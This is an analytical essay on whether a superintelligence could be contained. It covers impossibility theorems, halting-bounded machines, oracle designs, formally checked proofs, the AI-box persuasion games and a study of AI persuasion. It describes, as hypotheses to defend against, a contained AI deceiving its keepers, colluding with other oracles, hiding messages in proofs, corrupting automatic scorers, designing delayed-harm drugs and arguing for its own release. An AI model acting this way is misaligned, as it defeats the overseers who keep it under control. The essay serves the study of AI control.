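Zhang explains that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. Some of these are true statements that a particular equation has no solution. A program that searches for a solution to such an equation is harmless because it will search forever, but a checker that reasons from those axioms can never clear it. The verdict would be "don't know", and the keeper would lose the use of a harmless program.

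Programmers routinely accept this kind of loss. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) points out that many programming languages restrict how people may write a program so that certain properties become decidable, which makes the languages less flexible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a neater example, a gate that decides which upgrades an AI may make to itself. For any such gate, the paper constructs an upgrade that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The gate will be wrong about that upgrade either way, but its designers can choose to have it reject the upgrade, in which case the AI only misses an improvement.

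Alfonseca and colleagues rule out this solution by definition. In their terminology box, a machine is "containable" only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Neither a cautious checker nor a sealed vault meets both conditions.

Caution does require proof, though, and testing is a poor substitute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers checkers that test a system on a finite set of inputs and pass it if it behaves well on all of them. For every such checker, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest, which is a mathematical form of the treacherous turn. The result assumes that the verdict depends only on observed behaviour, so it doesn't apply to checkers that read the program itself.

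A tiny error rate may be less comforting than it sounds. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones without worrying. But phone apps don't search for the rare case in which the safeguards fail, and an unfriendly superintelligence might. If it knew enough about the checker, the checker's error rate on ordinary programs would be a poor guide to its error rate on the superintelligence.

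### Choosing a program that people can check

A checker that rejects every useful program is safe but has no practical value, so its value depends largely on whether builders can write a powerful system that it would approve. CSER's main objection to the theorem is that builders never have to deal with arbitrary programs. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers likewise prove properties of particular programs, including whole operating systems, and they can write a program in a way that makes the proof easier.

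Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They acknowledged that formal verification, which means proving programs correct, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argued that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way and still help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because it would need to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world.

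CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. Being able to run a program also doesn't mean being able to act on its result. An ordinary computer without a printer can run almost any program, but it can't print.

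This seems to me a decisive answer to the theorem. CSER claims only that much for it, and grants that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice. An early version of the objection did not persuade Alfonseca. When Pearson (2016) reported for Motherboard the suggestion that people could make an AI behave well without being able to predict it, Alfonseca answered that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligence never caused harm. He may be right, but he had not proved this.

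"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) uses busy beavers to illustrate how hard programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. The paper notes that about 40 candidates with only five internal states had resisted all analysis, and asks how anyone could then hope to inspect a superintelligence. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. The example now supports both sides, because people can settle hard cases one at a time, but doing so took decades even for programs this small.

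Yampolskiy accepts CSER's distinction. He agrees that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully verifiable, and that in theory researchers can design a particular AI instead of having to examine one "as if gifted to us by aliens". But he doubts that this will help in practice. In 2020, a leading machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop at most 100, so he estimated that about 1 percent of researchers put safety first. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have at most a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI. That left about a 91 percent chance that people would have to deal with an arbitrary one.

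Conference attendance is weak evidence for a number like that, and the argument also changes the meaning of "arbitrary". If builders ignore safety, nobody will have proved anything about their system, but that doesn't show a proof is impossible. Yampolskiy's worry doesn't depend on the number. Developers train large AI models instead of writing them line by line, and nobody has proved that any leading model is harmless. But companies could change how they build AI.

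### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that builders should start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. They care most about halting. If a machine always stops within a known number of steps, the HaltHarm argument does not apply to it, and questions about its behaviour become decidable.

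Many existing neural networks have a fixed number of layers, so they do a fixed amount of arithmetic and then produce an output. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs. A checker could in principle try them all and pass each output to a judge, a function that returns TRUE for acceptable outputs and FALSE for others.

Testing every possible input is infeasible in practice. A message of 125 ordinary characters takes up 1,000 bits, so there are about 10^301 possible inputs of that length. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the machine produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the machine gives a harmless dummy answer instead. The system then releases only outputs that the judge approves, whatever the network does internally.

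Agents are harder, because they run a model again and again in a loop, and the loop might never end. The paper offers two remedies. One is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The other is to give the system a goal of the form

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the better guarantee. It works whatever the system wants, whereas the cost works only if the system really pursues *U*, and whether builders can give a system the goal they intend is the original problem.

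The proposal makes real progress, because the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't apply to machines of this kind. Melo and colleagues say that this makes the machines checkable in principle but doesn't make them aligned. The hardest part now is building the judge. To decide whether a drug recipe or a piece of software is acceptable, the judge would have to predict what happens when people use it, and Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written a function that does this. A machine may also have sent messages or changed other computers before it halted.

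Gumbau Mezquita makes three further objections:

- Checking even one finite machine can be impossibly slow. Chess is finite, so a perfect way to play exists, but with around 10^44 positions no computer could find it by going through them all.
- No algorithm can certify a property for every possible finite machine at once.
- A certificate for today's system doesn't carry over if the system rewrites itself tomorrow, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will.

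The objection about slowness is serious, but it concerns the worst case, which builders could try to avoid. A project needs a certificate only for the machine it has, not for every possible machine. The objection about rewriting matters if people let the system modify itself freely. They could instead make it stop after each change and wait for a new check, which Gumbau Mezquita accepts as a real option, though one that takes time and makes the system less available. He says only a system that has stopped changing can keep its certificate, and he calls such a system narrow. But a superintelligence need not be able to rewrite itself.

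### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy bases his pessimism on more than computability. He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would be good for them.

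He argues that none of these gives people both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox in which a person orders the AI to "Disobey!" Obeying that order would mean disobeying it, so the AI fails to follow it either way. This shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. It doesn't show whether people can still stop the AI, which matters more for control.

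His argument about the other end of the scale is better. An AI that overrides people's foolish or malicious orders protects them but reduces their control, while one that always obeys leaves them exposed to their own mistakes. People can trade some control for protection, or the reverse, but cannot have a full guarantee of both. This is a good reason to doubt that "safe and under control" is a single goal, but it applies to any powerful tool and doesn't establish whether a barrier would contain an AI.

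Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from a dozen other fields. Many of them, such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, concern the difficulty of combining people's values, and so bear on whether anyone could make a system friendly. A theorem from control theory is more relevant to containment. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model it. But the theorem describes an ideal regulator, which keeps a system's results as close as possible to a target, and it is easier to build a barrier that only limits what gets out.

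Yampolskiy requires 100 percent certainty and concludes that people can have "safer AI" at best. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and says that the halting problem and related results together prove containment impossible. By these standards, people have never controlled a horse or a power station either. To support the main claim, a proof would have to show that barriers make no difference to the outcome. A proof that barriers fall short of certainty applies equally to a barrier that fails once in a million years and one that fails on the first day.

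### Barriers that predict nothing

Harm and Control work like a guard who predicts what a prisoner would do if released and opens the door only if the prisoner would do no harm. Most prisons instead rely on walls, which stop a prisoner even if nobody knows his plans. Likewise, a computer with no network connection can't send a message over the network, whichever program it is running.

The theorem doesn't apply to barriers of this kind, and the 2021 paper assumes one. It describes "a best-case scenario" in which people contain a superintelligence perfectly and experts test it to decide whether to let it out. According to the theorem, the experts have no infallible general test. Step 3 of the proof similarly treats running *T* as harmless because a Turing machine, the idealised computer used in the proof, is isolated from the outside world. Someone who thinks that computation alone can breach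 any barrier would have to reject that step.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation, for example inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They rely on the familiar objections that an isolated machine is useless and that even a minimal channel may be unsafe, but neither objection is part of their proof.

A physical barrier still has to work as described. Engineers can be wrong about which signals a machine can send, and a gap in a metal cage can't be found by proving things about programs. The keeper can also avoid making predictions only as long as nobody uses the output. Anyone considering building a device that the system designed has to judge what it would do, which is the question Harm was supposed to answer. But they have to answer it only for that device, and they can reject the design if they aren't sure. The judgement may be easy for some outputs,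 such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. For a new drug it may take years of trials, and the system that designed the drug may understand it better than anyone running them.

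## Whether an isolated system can be useful

An AI's owners could easily stop it from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* to show that the difficulty is in keeping an AI contained while using it. People want a superintelligence to cure cancer or invent technology that they could not invent themselves, so somebody has to receive what it designs and make it.

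Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the AI may talk to only one human, whom they call Alice. To make the new technology, she will almost certainly have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. This is true even if she is incorruptible and the box stays locked, as long as she builds what the AI designs. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think she could check the design first. They compare this to studying a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick you.

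The argument assumes that no human can check an answer that no human could have produced, which is false for some answers. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute, and an AI would gain nothing by lying about it. The usefulness of a sealed system therefore depends partly on how many valuable answers are like this one, and partly on whether people can make other answers safe by keeping them short or by changing what the system gets rewarded for.

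### The case for oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable problems with oracles in *Thinking inside the box*. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that an oracle could give people brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills", or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. The paper still argues that oracles are "strictly safer" than AIs that act freely.

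A box removes many ways to escape, even if it leaves some. An AI with access to a factory could get out by many physical routes that an oracle doesn't have. The paper recommends crude barriers over sophisticated ones because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock using only a blinking light, but it couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

Another reason is that people would more easily agree on what a safe oracle is. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This simpler goal makes the designers' task much smaller, but only if they can give a system the goal they intend. Accuracy is also less of a safeguard than it seems, since a system can still steer people by choosing which truths to mention.

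The paper also suggests spot checks. The keepers ask only questions that people could answer given enough time. They then pick a thousand of the oracle's answers at random and work out each one in full. If all thousand are right, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its answers are wrong. They have to pick the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could predict which questions they would check might be honest only about those.

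This is a good test of general reliability, but it would probably miss rare disasters. If one answer in a million were lethal and the rest were true, a thousand checks would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the lethal one. And if people ask only questions they could answer themselves, the oracle only saves them time. The keepers could instead put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all told the same one. The keepers could use this method for harder questions, but they would have to be sure that the oracles could not predict each other's answers.

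### How much a short answer can carry

Before asking a yes-or-no question, the keepers can decide what they would do after each answer and check whether either action would be disastrous if the answer were a lie. If neither would be, they can safely ask the question, whatever the system's goals are.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) builds on this idea with a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and could write at least one message that would lead to its release. An oracle free to write anything would write that message, so the low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its keepers have already examined. If none of those answers would lead to its release, the best it can do is earn its ordinary reward by answering well.

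The method works only while the list of possible messages is short enough to examine. The width of a channel is usually measured in bits, and *n* bits allow 2^*n* different messages, so the list doubles with each added bit.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 | 3 |
| One choice from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | about 1 million |
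| 40 characters from 27 symbols | 190 | about 1.8 × 10^57 |
| A page of 2,000 such characters | 9,510 | about 10^2,863 |

The 40-character channel comes from a reader's comment on *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety*, which lists successive barriers against a dangerous AI and estimates each one's chance of working. The reader imagined an AI that could send only the letters a to z and spaces, 40 characters at a time, to a group of keepers who would all have to agree before it could be released. The keepers would ask it for insights into alignment. The reader thought this unlikely to work, but could not see why so many people put the chance at around 1 percent.

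Each of the 27 symbols carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits, so a 40-character message carries about 190 bits. That allows about 10^57 possible messages, too many for anyone to examine in advance. Most are gibberish, but the system chooses which one to send. The keepers would have to judge each message after reading it, and by then it would already have had whatever effect it has on a reader. However, a 40-character message is only as long as "Check the reward signal for hidden loops", so it could contain a hint but not the blueprint for a machine.

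Short answers can also add up to a long message, since 190 yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as 40 characters of text. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe keepers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but want an answer from 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. The keepers might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. They can check the 32 messages each oracle could send, but the two halves can combine in 1,024 ways, and two halves that are harmless separately might be dangerous together.

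If the keepers can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they consult the second, the first oracle has no reason to help the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, the oracles can collude. A single oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions can likewise use one answer to prepare for a later one, so the design requires an oracle that cares only about the reward for its present answer. Keepers would also have to control when an answer appears, because a "yes" that might arrive at any of 1,000 moments carries about ten extra bits of information.

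Bits measure how many messages are possible, not how much harm a message can do. A one-bit answer can cause a catastrophe if engineers trust it to tell them whether a reactor is safe to start. But ten bits may be fairly safe. Suppose a company's chemists have designed 1,000 possible drugs, and a sealed system picks the one to test first. The company then runs all its usual trials. At worst, the system chooses the worst drug on the chemists' list, and a good choice could save years of work. Such a system is useful but has little power, a combination that the example of the buried computers doesn't allow for. However, it could never supply a drug that the chemists hadn't thought of.

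A low-bandwidth oracle's forecast can also come true because people act on it. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors who hear the forecast may buy that share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer stays the best after people have heard it. They also suggest a way to ask what will succeed when nobody can say afterwards what would have happened otherwise. To find a promising research project, a funder would fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

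### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers and tries to remove the reason to manipulate the people who read them. It works like this:

1. The keepers ask about something that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random process decides whether anyone will see it.
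3. In a small share of cases, the answer stays hidden for good. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and the keepers shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule under which the oracle does best, on average, by giving its honest expectation. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², a penalty that grows with the square of the error. An answer that tricked its readers would earn nothing, because the reward is always zero when there are readers. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody ever saw its prediction.

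Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction stayed hidden, the company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the company made 70 percent of that fixed profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. So a company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. During training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on predictions people read did not.

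An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. The prediction would be self-fulfilling. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy to be safer, and sometimes people would want it to. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the prediction will prove false because people acted on it.

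But this limits what the keepers can ask. Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either kind of oracle. In the announcement, *Contest*, he admitted that the keepers could no longer ask whatever they liked or hold long discussions to clarify terms, and that a counterfactual answer describes a world other than the real one. The keepers also need a way to score the hidden answers. As Armstrong and O'Rourke explain, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. And if the keepers respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which people have read the second one's reply.

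The design also has an easily overlooked channel, because the automatic scoring system processes the answer even when no person reads it. An oracle that could corrupt this system would not need to predict anything, so the guarantee holds only if the system cannot be manipulated. Securing it is a smaller problem than making every human reader safe, but a superintelligence would probably be good at attacking software.

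The design's most serious weakness is its assumption that the oracle wants only the reward. Such an oracle would have no incentive to manipulate people, but an unfriendly system with aims of its own would. If people read 99 answers in 100, that system would care most about those 99, because they are its chance to affect the world, and getting no reward for them would not deter it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the ideal oracle as one that ignores any influence its predictions have. It argues that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody knows how to train one. It also warns that the counterfactual designs people have some idea how to build are less safe than certain others they don't know how to build.

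The two designs therefore fail in different circumstances. A vetted list of short answers limits even an unfriendly system, as long as the keepers ask few questions and have judged every answer correctly. A counterfactual oracle can write whole pages, but its safety depends on whether its builders gave it the right motive, and the box was meant to protect people in case they had not.

### Answers that people can check

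A machine can fully check some answers, so the system's motives hardly matter for them. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. People commonly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Someone states a theorem, a person or machine supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof and why.

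In October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof of this kind for the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the AI proof covers every dimension and relies on a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The result also settles two other famous problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction.

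The case shows how valuable a very narrow output can be. Mathematicians had wanted this result for 35 years, and only a text file had to leave the machine. A strictly isolated system could have delivered the same file without anyone having to trust it or carry out instructions they didn't understand. However, the model wasn't an isolated superintelligence, so its success doesn't show that isolation would contain one.

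This saves a lot of human effort. OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in August 2026, and the software company noze noted in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that anyone checking the translation into Lean had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release also listed the axioms behind each result, so readers could see whether any were unusual. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean. One of these papers is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes only nine lines. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to exclude.

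People don't have to read the proof, which matters because a valid proof can contain a hidden message, for instance in unnecessary steps that the kernel will accept. If the keepers write the statement themselves, let the kernel check the proof, and delete the file unread, they receive only one bit, which is whether the kernel accepted the proof. The system could not pass off a false theorem as true, whereas an ordinary oracle could lie with its one bit. It could still choose which theorems to withhold proofs of, which gives it some influence over what people learn. The checking software is also exposed to whatever the system writes, so the keepers would want a simple kernel and preferably a second one written independently.

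However, mathematicians want to understand a proof, not just know whether it is correct. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the October announcement, OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand them. These groups have to read the proofs, which may contain more than their publishers realise. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a paper on matrix multiplication, released in November, also contained the solution to an open problem about circuits. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The discovery was welcome and nobody had tried to hide it, but the oversight suggests how hard it would be to find something that a superintelligence did want to hide.

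### Where checking stops

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone formalizing the claim that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes mistakenly wrote "every number that is both odd and even". The statement would be true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Real mistakes are less obvious. Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta describing formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks was "riddled with errors".

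The technology has improved greatly since then. In September a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had worked. But an unfriendly system might deliberately mistranslate a problem, so its keepers would be wise to write the statement themselves or at least check each definition in it. This is manageable for the zeta function because the nine lines use a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. A statement that relies on hundreds of new definitions would be much harder to check.

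A true theorem can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) includes work on cryptography, the study of codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. If a system found a fast way to break a widely used code, a proof that the method worked would make the method more dangerous. The kernel can't distinguish harmless theorems from harmful ones. People would have to consider a theorem's uses before asking for its proof, but they can't always foresee those uses. AI systems showed this in 2026 when they refuted several assumptions about hard problems.

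Computer programs are a partial exception to the rule that practical inventions are hard to check, because keepers could require a proof that each program meets a specification. For a program that sorts lists, the proof would have to show that it returns the same items in the right order for every possible list. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification doesn't limit how long the program may run or which files it may open, the program could take any amount of time or open any file and still pass.

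Drugs and machines have no such checker. Proving that a drug is harmless would require a formal statement of what it must not do to a human body and a model of the body accurate enough to reason from, and nobody has either. Doctors run trials instead, which resemble the spot checks on an oracle's answers. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 8 million people harmed if everyone on Earth took the drug. Trials are adequate for most drugs because ordinary drugs are not designed to hide their harms, but a superintelligence that knew how long a trial would last could design a drug whose harm appeared later.

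Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case about the inventions they have in mind, which are also the ones that companies most hope to sell. Alice could refuse to build any machine she didn't understand and still get theorems, verified programs and good choices from lists that people had written. Those would be quite useful, though much less so than a cure for cancer.

Help with alignment would be more useful than any of these, because developers could use it to build a friendly system while the unfriendly one was still contained. The reader who proposed the 40-character channel suspected that insights into alignment are much easier to verify than to find. If someone could define a friendly program precisely in Lean, an unfriendly system could supply a program with a proof that it met the definition, and Lean's kernel would reject the proof if it were invalid. But nobody knows how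 to write that definition. Without it, the keepers would have to read the system's advice about friendliness and judge it by whether it convinced them.

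## Whether human keepers can refuse to release it

If keepers judge a superintelligence's advice by whether it convinces them, the system might also convince them to release it. Many people doubt this because a keeper can always say no. Yudkowsky thinks a mind faster and better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. In 2002 he began playing the part of the AI in tests with people who disagreed.

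### The AI-box experiments

Two people play an AI and its keeper in a private text chat that lasts at least two hours. The keeper may decide in advance never to release the AI. If the keeper doesn't release it, the AI player pays them a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, offering $10, and against David McFadzean that July, offering $20. Both let him out.

After the second game he wrote rules for future players:

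- The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or threaten real harm.
- The keeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the keeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine.
- The keeper has to keep talking, but may resist by any means, including illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
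- The keeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
- The AI player supplies the results of any test. If the keeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to have provided one, and both players treat it as real.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Because of the secrecy rule, nobody can read a winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them.

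Yudkowsky described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* By then people were offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. That makes three releases in five games. He has hinted only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

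Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* (2013), Tuxedage reported persuading a keeper called SoundLogic to release the AI. A third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Before the game, SoundLogic couldn't imagine what kind of argument might persuade him. On reflection, he no longer stood by his decision, and he suggested that Tuxedage had put him into a "let the AI out" phase. Tuxedage lost three other games that year and considers AI victories the exception.

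In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a player known as datawitch describes losing to a housemate after about four hours, despite having thought this was impossible. The AI player lost in both *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*. One of the winning keepers found the game uninteresting. Such games are probably undercounted, since keepers who win easily have little reason to write about it.

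### What the games can show

If keepers gave in only once in a hundred games, three or more releases would occur in about one of every 100,000 five-game series. Yudkowsky's record is therefore good evidence that at least some confident people will give in, even to a human, but it is weak evidence of how many will. If his five opponents had been a random sample of keepers, the result would fit any true rate from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't a random sample. His policy after the first two games was to play only people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He made an exception for the three who offered large stakes, although he thought they were just curious. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

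Money may have made a difference, because Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes but only one of three with large ones. The keeper who released him in that high-stakes game had decided to ignore the money, and later said Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to refuse. That keeper still supports boxing. Some readers of datawitch's account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could talk them into a release.

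Another reader objected that datawitch knew no dangerous superintelligence would be released. This is the main weakness of the games as evidence. A player might open the box because they agree that the fictional keeper should, or because they think a release would make people take AI more seriously, and neither reason would apply to a real system. datawitch replied that the game is also much easier for the keeper, who only has to resist a human for a few hours.

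The game's rules make containment look harder in one way and easier in another. A keeper in the game can't check any claim, whereas a real one could test the cancer cure. A reader of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said he would respond to most of what a real contained AI told him by sleeping on it and asking some other intelligent people. But a real system could escape human control without being explicitly released, for example through the useful designs it gave people.

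Publishing the conversations would settle some doubts, but perhaps not many. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives a detailed account of a game that the AI won. One reader replied that they would never do what that keeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would say this, though the reader may still have been right.

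### Three reasons for letting it out

A keeper might release a system because it manipulated them, because they had good reason to expect benefits, or because they feared a worse AI. Defences against one of these may not work against the others.

Manipulation bypasses the keeper's judgement. SoundLogic's change of mind is a sign of manipulation, since a sound argument should still look sound a week later. Tuxedage warns keepers not to feel sympathy for the AI or let it set the pace of the conversation. Delay is a natural defence, because pressure that works for an afternoon will probably fail if the keeper has to wait a week before acting on a decision and has no contact with the system in the meantime.

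Delay helps much less when the benefits are real. In a thought experiment posted to a mailing list in 2001, people visit a contained superintelligence one at a time, and none of them has a key. The system is always very nice and never asks to leave. The first visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, the second with advice that saves her marriage, the third with a proof of a famous conjecture, the fourth with insights that bring peace of mind to thousands of followers, and the fifth with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

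When the visitors return, the billionaire offers the AI's owner $5 billion to let it run an investment fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician hopes to correspond with it. The followers hold a vigil on the owner's lawn. The pharmacologist asks for it to have a chemistry laboratory, citing all the lives it could repair. Even if the owner refuses them all, the board of directors, the government or an employee with a backup copy might agree.

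Nobody in this story has lost their mind or broken a promise. The visitors are asking for more of something that has helped them, and a week's delay would only give them time to organise. Their mistake is to treat the system's good conduct as evidence that it is friendly. The evidence changes the odds as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(good conduct | friendly) / P(good conduct | unfriendly).

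Suppose the owner thinks the system is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and that a friendly one would certainly behave well. An unfriendly one that wants to get out has nearly as much reason to behave well, so the owner puts the chance that it will at 95 percent. Seeing the system behave well should then raise the owner's estimate that it is friendly from 50 percent to just over 51 percent. Its help to later visitors adds little evidence, because an unfriendly system has the same reason to help the fifth visitor as the first.

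An owner who accepts this calculation can resist the petitioners. But if good conduct is not evidence that a system is friendly, a friendly system can't secure its release by behaving well, and people may lose an enormous amount by keeping it in. The person who devised the thought experiment pointed out that keeping a system in a box is easy if nobody ever wants to let it out. The difficulty comes from wanting to release a friendly system but not an unfriendly one.

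One argument for releasing a contained superintelligence is that some careless group will eventually build a worse one without a box, and only another superintelligence can stop it. On this argument, the people who built the contained system were probably more careful about its goals too, since they were careful enough to contain it, so the keeper should release it before the careless group succeeds. A keeper can accept this reasoning without liking or trusting the system.

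One reply to the AI's argument for release is that its builders used a box because they weren't confident about its goals, whereas a group that didn't use one might have had better reasons for confidence. Another is that if one project used a box, the next may too, and people could then compare the two systems before releasing either. A third is that an unfriendly system could make the same argument word for word.

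A contained system may argue that its keepers should release it to stop a more dangerous rival, and it may be right. Suppose the keepers think their system has a 0.5 chance of being friendly and the rival only a 0.2 chance, and they have no other way to stop the rival. Releasing their system is then the better gamble, even though they don't trust it. They can at least check for themselves whether the rival exists. But the rival's keepers may be hearing the same argument about them, and both teams could then release their systems because each fears the other is about to.

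### Measured persuasion

Existing AI systems are better than skilled people at changing minds in a text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

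| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift towards the proposal (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
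| 43 of the debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

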